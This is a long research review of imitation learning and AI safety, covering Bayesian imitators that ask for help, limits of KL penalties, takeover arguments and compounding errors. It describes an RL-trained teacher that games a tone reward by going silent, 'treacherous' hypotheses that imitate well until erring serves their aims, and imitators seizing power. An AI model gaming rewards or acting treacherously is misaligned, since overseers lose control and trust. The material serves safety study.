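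Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, although models trained only on old text now allow tests of the same kind. Smaller experiments have tested whether a model can use meanings that it gets only from its prompt. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which every symbol changes its meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model can work out a symbol's meaning only from how it combines with the others. The transformers were almost always right, so a model with fixed weights can evidently make sense of unfamiliar symbols. But these models had trained on many puzzles of the same form, whereas a model trained without linear algebra would have had no practice with matrices under any name.

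*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives Byrnes more support. It tests openly available language models on new meanings that the prompt defines. The models often encode these meanings in their activations but have trouble using them, either to predict the next token or in a simple task that requires a model of a small world. If that holds more widely, models often represent a new concept but make little use of it, which is a slightly different weakness from the one Byrnes describes.

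*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large test. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on those documents. Ten leading models, all allowed to reason before answering, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents the success rate fell below 1%, so the models did learn from them and use what they learned. They did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to find a law in experimental data or reason inside a simulated environment.

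These scores date from February 2026, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since. It is also unclear from the scores why the models failed. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from ignoring what the document contained, and a model can ignore a rule it would have understood. An invented legal system is also built mostly from familiar ideas such as precedent and liability, so it is a good test of whether models can combine known concepts in new ways, but a weaker test of how they handle concepts they lack.

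### From Elo 2500 to Elo 3500

Byrnes had earlier applied his argument to a plan called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Cole Wyeth, who worked on it with Abram Demski, wanted to make AI more capable in small, safe steps. A person would take advice from an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, under a protocol designed to keep bad advice from hurting them. Developers would record what the pair did, train a successor to imitate it, and repeat the process with a slightly better advisor. Byrnes objected that the first round of imitation would lose the person's ability to figure things out over weeks and months, and with it most of what made the person useful. Wyeth thought that a good enough imitation of a human would include the human ability to learn.

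To make the disagreement concrete, Byrnes described a bet about chess. AlphaZero trains by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, roughly grandmaster strength, and stops. A transformer then trains on the whole history of that improvement, from Elo 0 to 2500. The bet is whether the transformer, with no further training and no self-play, can extend the history to a player rated 3500. A player rated 2500 can expect to score about 0.3% of the available points against one rated 3500, so the transformer would have to produce a player that almost never loses to any player in its training data. Byrnes felt very strongly that the transformer couldn't do this.

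The pseudonymous writer gwern thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to put search into a network. AlphaZero improves by trying out moves and replies, evaluating the resulting positions, and using the results to correct its initial estimate. A language model could do this in writing. A Go board with an estimated value for each point takes a few hundred tokens to write down, so a prompt of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards. That is enough for the 196 positions reached by the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each. The model would use these positions to revise its estimate of the original board, train on the revised estimate, and then go on to the next position.

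This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an imitator can't search. Search is a procedure that can be written out as text, and a model can learn to continue such text. Byrnes didn't particularly object to it. He pointed out that he had never said AI needed a separate search program, only that some process had to update the weights as the system ran. There is such a process in gwern's scheme, so the scheme doesn't meet the terms of the bet. The model trains on estimates that its own search has improved and that no expert supplied.

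Wyeth first called the claim "certainly false". Byrnes asked why, in that case, a future imitator should be able to advance a hard subject beyond what people already understood, which looks like the same feat. Wyeth replied that he had meant present systems. A future imitator, he said, could reach 3500 if it had access to the chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would, and it wouldn't have to use AlphaZero's method of search and training. But Byrnes had ruled out playing any games, so the two were discussing different systems.

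Later in the exchange, Wyeth described a system that would be trained only to imitate but would update itself while running. It would either change its own weights, using a method learned in training, or rely on activations rich enough to serve the same purpose. He doubted that written tokens would be enough. Byrnes agreed that such a system could work in principle if its designers started with a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. Imitation would then only have to find the algorithm in that family that behaved like the person being imitated.

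Neither Byrnes nor Wyeth has much evidence about how much of the learning algorithm the designers must write themselves. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms choose among about 100 bits' worth of options, far less than the information in a typical algorithm's source code. But Wyeth's system would have a huge record of people learning things to guide its search. Nobody knows how much that record would narrow the search.

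### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the AI field is making a mistake by building systems that stop learning when people start using them. He and his former student Khurram Javed make this case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview. They have a stake in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously.

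Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. A system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. More data from people won't remove the need to adjust, because people have recorded so little of the world. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echo, as a bat does. It has no expert pilot to copy, and someone would have to solve the problem before they could write useful demonstrations. A drone that learned from its own flights could start learning without those demonstrations.

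Copying an expert exactly is sometimes a mistake. Javed says that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords just as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, because his mouth has a different shape. Nobody else knows which movements would produce the right sound from his body, so he has to find them by trying. The block-stacking robot in *Against mimicry* had a similar problem, because it was too slow to use the human's method.

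One of the interviewers objected that people can't learn to reach space from experience alone, because they have to think a rocket through before anyone has launched it. Sutton agreed that a mind must be able to plan and imagine. He thinks AI lacks the ability to learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Go programs plan well, but their designers gave them the rules. He allowed that there was probably a counterexample, and DeepMind's MuZero seems to be one, since it plans with a model of its games that it learned without being told the rules. Javed makes the safer claim that systems don't yet plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves. An athlete does this when she invents a private name for a small movement and then practises it.

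On this account, the fire commander's example is consistent with Sutton's argument. The commander could rehearse the rescue in his head because years of handling harnesses and lifting people had given him a good model of both. Sutton's argument is about where such a model comes from and how it gets corrected when it is wrong. It gives a strong reason to expect that an imitator that no longer learns will fall behind as unexpected things keep happening, but a much weaker reason to expect its first plan in a new situation to be bad, if human text has already supplied a decent model.

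The alternative is not ready either, because a large network updated on one new example at a time tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes it is "totally curable". The proposed cure would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights hardly change. An algorithm called continual backprop would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network starts with. Javed doubts that engineers could just apply these methods to an existing language model, and expects to have to train a new one from scratch.

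### When the weights have to change

Many developers hope to avoid the problem by giving models better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using their notes and at finding things in long prompts. AI companies already train models in a similar skill, since a model that fills its context window has to summarise its work for the instance that continues it. This may be enough for much everyday work, just as a new employee can do much of a job with a good handover document.

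The fullest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tests eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrite the model's prompt or keep a playbook of advice, and others change its weights. In one experiment, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that rewrites the prompt improved finance scores by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. The only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels was a form of fine-tuning that uses the previous version of the model as a teacher to keep the new version close to it.

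The ranking depended on the kind of change the model faced. When facts in Wikipedia were revised from month to month, the same fine-tuning method was slow to replace the old ones. Reinforcement learning did better, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. In a web application where each action altered what the model faced next, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the untrained model on task chains of every length. The researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That supports Sutton's general point, but all the tasks involve familiar kinds of skills and facts, and a small model may make worse use of notes than a large one.

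For skills that a model nearly has already, changing its weights can have almost the same effect as changing its prompt. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes weight updates that replace examples in a model's prompt. On a set of problems with numerical answers, the original model got 40.8% right from the bare question and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions in its prompt. The updated model got 59.1% from the bare question, almost exactly the original model's score when the prompt included a phrase that prompts it to reason. The update mainly replaced an instruction to use an ability the model already had, so the result is weak evidence about concepts the model lacks.

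Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training facts into a model one after another and measuring separately whether it can repeat a fact and whether it can reason with it. The same distinction applies to Byrnes's student, who could memorise every sentence of the textbook in a week and still be unable to solve a problem.

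NVIDIA has described a method in which a model keeps training by next-token prediction on a long text as it reads, compressing the text into its weights. The weights change while the model is in use, as Byrnes and Sutton want, but the training objective is still imitation. Such a model might get further with the linear algebra textbook than one with frozen weights. It would have more trouble doing what Cayley did, because predicting a text gives it no direct reward for working out something the text doesn't contain.

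## What an ideal imitator does when its evidence runs out

Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor would succeed where he expects a transformer to fail. But even an ideal predictor has to learn from demonstrations, and the commander's earlier rescues may not be enough to determine what he would order at the overpass. Theorists have worked out how an ideal predictor would act in such a case. Any mistake it made there could not be due to a small network or a poor training procedure.

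### Two hypotheses about one commander

The ideal in question is a Bayesian imitator. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the expert, each of them a complete policy, and gives each one a prior weight. After every demonstration it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what the expert did, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. To act, it uses the weighted average

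$$\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_j w_j\, \pi_j(a \mid s)$$

where $w_j$ is the current weight of policy $\pi_j$. Cohen's household in *Just Imitate Humans?* would have frozen the single most probable policy, whereas this imitator keeps every hypothesis that still fits.

Suppose two hypotheses are left. Under the first, which has weight 0.9, the commander imagines each rescue and changes the plan if the imagined rescue goes wrong. Under the second, which has weight 0.1, he orders the harness whenever someone is stuck above a drop. The harness was fine in every recorded rescue, so both hypotheses predicted all his orders. At the overpass, the first predicts the ladder belt and the second predicts the harness. If the imitator samples its action from these weighted predictions, it will order the harness one time in ten, although the real commander never would.

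More rescues of the same kind won't change the prior's nine-to-one ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. A common prior halves a policy's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it, so a ratio of nine to one means the first policy's program is about 3.2 bits shorter. The prior could easily have favored the other policy, since a fixed rule about harnesses is probably simpler to write down than a procedure for imagining rescues. But a single recorded rescue in which the commander's rehearsal changed his order would eliminate the fixed rule.

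### Asking the human

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that hands such decisions back to the human. It ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human to choose with the remaining probability.

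With $\alpha = 0.05$, the imitator at the overpass keeps both hypotheses. The lowest probability they give the belt is zero, as is the lowest they give the harness, so the imitator is certain to ask. The commander orders the belt, which eliminates the harness rule. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the imitator would have dropped the second hypothesis and ordered the belt without asking, which is correct here but less cautious. When the hypotheses differ only in degree, it asks some of the time. If one gives the belt 0.7 and the harness 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5, the minimums are 0.5 for the belt and 0.3 for the harness, so it asks the remaining 20% of the time.

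The guarantee follows from the minimum. Let $p$ be the probability that the human would take some action and $\theta$ the probability that the imitator asks. If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator picks the action unaided with a probability of at most $p$, and the human picks it when asked with a probability of $\theta p$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)p$. Something the human would never do stays impossible, and something unlikely becomes at most twice as likely at any one step. Over a long run these factors multiply, so the imitator also has to ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

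$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. They then show that an event which would have been extremely unlikely with the human in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, though the second bound shrinks much more slowly than the first.

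Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. This includes the theory of DAgger, a training method that also queries the expert. The new result doesn't need restarts, but it does require the human's true policy to be on the list from the beginning, which nobody can guarantee in practice. It also requires $\alpha$ to be well below $w$, because the chance that the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis is at least $1-\alpha/w$. There is no general method for estimating $w$. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

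The proven bound on how much the imitator asks for help is enormous. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows roughly as $1/w^4$. In a toy test, the human was a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this setup is about $10^{50}$, while the sum it bounds was probably no more than a few hundred. The method may therefore work far better than anyone has proved, although the imitator's hypotheses in this test included the true one.

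In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), where Cohen presented the result to alignment researchers, Christiano argued that the imitator might have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are a million hypotheses, all but one false, and each false one matches the human perfectly except at one decision of its own. Each question then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the imitator may have to ask a million questions. With a realistic prior, it could need to ask more than is physically possible.

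Cohen agreed about the arithmetic but found the case preposterous. He said that a paragraph of real human text would contradict at least half of the leading hypotheses at once, and that while this continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. He and Christiano then argued about the hypotheses that would survive this stage, which might include "treacherous" ones that predict the human well until an error would serve their own aims. Christiano thought the true hypothesis could easily take 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, in which case the number of questions might reach $2^{100}$. Cohen expected the true one to be shorter, because a treacherous program has to work out the human's answer before deciding whether to give it. The exchange ended with Christiano's reply that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a part isn't always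 simpler than the whole.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger first objected that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed away the difficulty, since nobody can guarantee that a trained network is a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained that Bayes's rule represents the training process, not the finished network. But Hubinger still thought most of the danger lies in the ways real training differs from Bayes's rule, which the theorem does not address.

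Later work has looked for versions with fewer requirements. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for combining a handful of existing models. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and is less likely to accept the output if some of the other models assign it a low probability. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it abstains. It would reject both the belt and the harness if it used the strictest setting and had one model for each hypothesis about the commander. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) covers the case where the expert's policy is not among the candidates. Requiring a perfect fit to the demonstrations might then rule out every candidate, so the method penalises candidates for disagreeing with the data instead of discarding them.

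Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that when some mistakes are irreparable, an algorithm must in general either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if no mistakes were irreparable, and its rate of asking can then fall towards zero.

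Asking for help is only a modest step toward making a plan. The commander at the overpass still has to think of using the ladder belt, and he has to be reachable while the woman is hanging there.

### What a reward-seeker can do with the imitator's doubt

Developers often use an imitator to constrain reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward if the system they are training moves too far from the imitator. A plan that no person would make should be very improbable under the imitator, and so should incur a large penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection is weak in new situations. Their result applies to imitation combined with reinforcement learning, and doesn't mean that an imitator alone would act strangely.

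The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the reward-seeker's policy and $\xi$ is the imitator's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a system earns reward for fast rescues and that the harness is the quickest thing to attach. The imitator gives the harness a probability of 0.1, so ordering it with certainty costs $\ln(1/0.1) = \ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. If the system had a budget of just 1 nat, it could still order the harness about 69% of the time. Measured against the commander himself, any chance of ordering the harness would cost an infinite amount.

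This can happen even though the imitator is so good. Imitation training keeps the divergence from the commander to the imitator small, and here it is only $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.1 nats. But a small divergence in that direction doesn't limit how far the reward-seeker can get from the commander.

The theorem generalises the harness rule to a much worse case. Any hypothesis about the human can be modified by adding a switch, so that the new policy matches the old one until some unprecedented event, then follows a plan that earns close to the maximum reward. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits of program, the prior gives the new policy at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one, and no demonstration made before the event can distinguish them. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives at least that share of its probability to reward-seeking, and a reward-seeker can adopt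 the plan for a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits over the rest of its run. $\Delta$ is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe, though it also includes the complexity of a number used in the search for the plan, which is harder to judge.

More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but there is always some simple event that has not happened yet. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however much driving their makers have recorded.

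They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The base model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a reinforcement learner that started from the same base model wrote the teacher's. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a fixed penalty budget for the whole conversation.

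With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few silences. After that, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added little. The teacher also used some of its limit to switch once from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats it couldn't force complete silence, but it used almost the whole limit trying, with some success. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student remarking "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat teacher 89%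 of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

This is decent evidence that simple, unhuman behaviour can be only a small departure from a real imitator. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian, there were only a few training runs, and a chat between a teacher and a student is not a new situation, at least until the teacher's silence makes it one. Cohen and colleagues also accept that they haven't confirmed one step of the argument, that plans close to the maximum reward tend to be simple, and the experiment doesn't confirm it either, since silence was simple for other reasons.

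Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks for help. Its probabilities are never higher than the human's, as long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, so a policy that stays within the penalty limit for this imitator also stays within it for the human. They summarise the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". At the overpass, the minimum probability for both actions is zero, so either action would exceed the limit and the reward-seeker has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator for a large language model. Using several models in place of the list of hypotheses might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible.

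In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader said that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another doubted that the problem was specific to imitation, since if past rewards tell you enough to judge a new situation, past behaviour probably also tells you what would be normal there. The reply was that reward extends to more new situations than behaviour does, because a person can sensibly reward a win at chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. This seems right for goals that are easy to recognise once achieved. It helps less in the overpass case, where "get her down quickly" was also easy to recognise and favoured the harness.

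A third reader saw a resemblance to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested also penalising text whose high-level summary looks abnormal. "The teacher ignored the student" would look odd in a summary even when each silent token incurs only a small penalty.

### Could the imitator plan too well?

The overpass example assumes that the wrong hypothesis about an expert is a cruder one. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worried that a learner might instead infer a more capable planner than the expert. If a flexible learner prefers simple explanations and trains on human decisions, it should learn a good approximation of the planning behind them, but the errors in that approximation may make it more dangerous than the original. For example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead and wants a limited amount of anything,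 but the learner might infer a planner with no such limits. Krueger has since explained that he meant planning beyond human ability, which is presumably simpler to specify than planning with all of a person's shortcuts. He was quite unsure how much this mattered, and allowed that small errors in the imitation might be harmless.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely badly. Against Krueger, they ask how a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell human plans from optimal ones. People who agonise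 for hours over the wording of a paper are trying hard, but they don't first seize power to prevent interruptions.

A learner might still find some contexts where everything people did happened to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data, and that "plan like a human, except in these three contexts" is a clumsy explanation. If a small change to the learner's model of people would improve its predictions, training will probably make that change.

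In the terms of the overpass example, the demonstrations have already ruled out an unlimited planner, because it would have behaved differently from people on countless ordinary days. When Cohen put this to Krueger, Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks often seem to learn in sudden steps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns to plan with human limits, and be dangerous in between. That would matter most if developers stopped training too early, or in areas where the data are thin.

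A reader who agreed that imitators are probably safe raised a different objection. Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the record doesn't show what people would do if they could. This is a real weakness, because "he would refuse absolute power" and "he would take it if he had the chance" predict the same actions in a life where the chance never comes. As with the belt and the harness, the evidence leaves their relative probability where the prior set it. There is some evidence on the question, since some people have held a great deal of power and many have written about what they would do with it. But Cohen and Hutter's argument is much weaker against an imitator that plans like a person and then acquires powers no person has had than against one that plans better than people do, which ordinary tasks would expose.

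Nobody in this dispute doubts that a good imitator would plan. Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that human reasoning of this kind is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and that predicting people requires nothing better. They add that someone writing a story about a superintelligence can outline its strategy but can't write a plan that would really work, so a system that imitates the writer won't produce one either. In their case for safety, then, the imitator's plans are at most about as good as a competent person's.

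The case also depends on the imitator being indistinguishable from a human, which seems hard to check in a situation where no human has acted. Testers can compare the imitator's choice with a person's in a familiar situation, but here a judge has to guess what the person would have done. Some guesses are easy, such as that the commander wouldn't seize the fire station by force. But a program that had learned to recognise his orders from past rescues might well accept the harness at the overpass, because he had ordered it so often, and reject the ladder belt as out of character.

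Testers could find out what the commander would do by staging the rescue and asking him, but the situation would then have a precedent.

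## How errors grow over a long sequence

An ideal imitator makes mistakes only in situations its demonstrations don't cover. Real imitators also make small mistakes in situations that are well covered, and these can lead them into unfamiliar ones. For example, a policy trained to copy a careful driver can drift towards the edge of the road. Over a long task, a tiny error rate can lead to many mistakes. The expected number depends on what we assume about the imitator, the expert and the world.

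### The quadratic bound

Supervised learning usually assumes that the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that this is false for an imitator, because its actions affect which situations it meets next.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and, in the situations the expert encounters, the cloned policy departs from the expert's choice with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 0.1, or on average one mistake every ten runs.

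Now suppose that the first mistake takes the policy somewhere no demonstration covers, and that it gets every later step wrong. Until then it has been in situations the expert would also have reached, so the measured error rate applies. The chance that it has gone wrong by any given step is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. Each of the $T$ steps is a mistake with at most that probability, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \le T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

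With the same numbers, the bound allows 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1. A policy would reach the bound if all the risk fell on the first step. A 10% chance of going wrong there, with no risk of first going wrong later, averages 0.001 per step over 100 steps, and one run in ten would consist of 100 mistakes. If the risk is the same at every step, the expected number of mistakes is about 5. In both cases, doubling the length of the task at the same average risk per step roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

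Ross and Bagnell showed that this worst case can occur in a world with only three possible situations, but it requires mistakes to be hard to recover from. If the policy usually recovers within ten steps, each slip leads to about ten mistakes, and the expected total is about 1. Drifting onto a grass verge is probably closer to this than to the worst case.

### Asking about the learner's own situations

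Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes while slowly passing control from the expert to the learner. They tried it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the demonstrations. In 2011 Ross and colleagues published DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which became better known.

DAgger starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. Engineers then let the cloned policy drive and record the situations it gets into, including those where it is heading off the road. The expert says what they would have done in each situation. The engineers add these answers to the original demonstrations, train a new policy on the combined data, and repeat the process with that policy. After several rounds, they keep the policy that does best.

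The quadratic bound arises because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while the learner ends up in others. DAgger trains the policy on the learner's own situations. If the final policy errs there with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, it makes $T\varepsilon$ expected mistakes over the task, because this rate already includes mistakes in situations that earlier mistakes led to. The added loss is at most $\mu T\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a wide lane, $\mu$ is small and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task. On a cliff road, a single wrong turn may ruin the rest of the task, so $\mu$ can be as large as $T$ and the growth is quadratic again.

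The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed asks for help before it acts, whereas DAgger lets the learner act and asks the expert afterwards. DAgger therefore needs a setting where the learner can fail safely, and an expert willing to give advice about bad situations they would never have got into themselves. For the fire commander, this would mean simulated rescues, since nobody would let a half-trained policy take charge of real ones.

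### LeCun's argument about language models

A language model also creates its own situations as it writes. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms models which write one token after another. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he set out the argument. Let $e$ be the probability that any generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

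$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a one in 23,000 chance. Cutting $e$ to 0.1% raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but the chance for 10,000 tokens is still only about one in 22,000. LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller but said it can't eliminate the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

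LeCun's argument differs from Ross and Bagnell's, though people often treat the two as the same. LeCun assumes a constant error rate and argues that long answers fail because a single error is enough to spoil one, whereas Ross and Bagnell argue that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. For an error rate of 0.001 per step and 100 steps, LeCun's formula gives a 90% chance of a flawless run. That figure is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's argument, since the extra mistakes they describe all occur in the other 10% of runs.

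The AI researcher Brando Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds the argument's algebra correct and says the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might make the process correct itself.

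The chance of an error-free answer depends heavily on whether errors are independent. A model might get one token in ten wrong on the hardest tenth of questions and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate would be 1%, as in the first example above, but 90% of its answers would have no errors, however long they were.

The error rate per token is also unlikely to be constant. Most tokens are almost settled by spelling, grammar or the earlier text, while a few, such as the digits in the answer to a multiplication, carry most of the risk. An answer's chance of being correct then depends on how many hard decisions it contains, and extra easy tokens barely lower it. But if the number of hard decisions grows in proportion to length, that chance still falls exponentially with length, as in LeCun's argument, with a smaller $e$.

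The most important of the three assumptions is that the model never recovers from an error. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, detect the mistake, and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of steps and, once off, gets back at 10% of steps. In the long run it is on track about 91% of the time, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. LeCun's formula could still be true of such a model, but $e$ would have to count only the mistakes it never repairs, and their rate can't be derived from the algebra.

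However, imitation may not teach a model much about recovering from its mistakes, because published text contains few of the mistakes that models make. One defender of LeCun's argument says the solution would be to apply DAgger to text, with humans correcting a collection of model-written errors many times the size of the internet, which nobody will ever do. But people do correct themselves in transcripts and worked solutions, and models can also learn to recover through reinforcement learning. Like DAgger, it trains a model on text the model wrote itself, but it needs only a reward instead of an expert's answer. So a chatbot that catches its own mistakes may not have learned to do so by imitation.

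### How log loss can remove the growth

For more than a decade, theorists mostly treated quadratic growth in error as unavoidable with plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this growth came from the earlier method of analysis. Earlier theorists asked how much harm a given per-step error rate can do, while Foster and colleagues ask how much harm remains after training on a given number of complete demonstrations.

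Their proof compares whole runs. Suppose for now that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert and the learner start in the same situation and meet the same chance events, their runs are identical until the first step on which they disagree. So the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whether we check the learner's choices along the expert's run or the expert's choices along the learner's run. The old analysis picked up an extra factor of $T$ when it moved from the expert's situations to the learner's, and this comparison avoids that factor.

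Log loss suits the proof because minimising it fits whole runs as well as single steps, just as next-token training fits whole texts. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, $R$ is the largest total reward possible, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates, a maximum reward of 1 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,530 demonstrations guarantee that the learner falls short of the expert by at most 0.1. That is true of a task with 50 steps and of one with 5,000.

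If the reward counts every correct step, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly. The example with 10 mistakes still holds, because $T^2\varepsilon$ is a correct bound for a policy whose error rate is known. The older theory combined this bound with the worst error rate that training could leave, but these two worst cases don't occur together. If the learner's disagreements are spread thinly over many runs, long demonstrations will expose them, so training leaves very few. If they are bunched together in a few unusual runs, $\varepsilon$ can be larger, but only those runs go wrong.

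The guarantee requires that the expert be among the candidates and that the number of candidates not grow with the length of the task. The second condition is reasonable when one set of parameters chooses every action, as in a transformer. A system with a separate policy for each step has far more to learn on a longer task, and quadratic growth returns if every step earns reward. DAgger can still help such a system. For systems that share parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert can improve on log-loss cloning in general. They construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which every imitator's shortfall is at least proportional to $T/N$, even if it can query the expert and mistakes are easy to undo.

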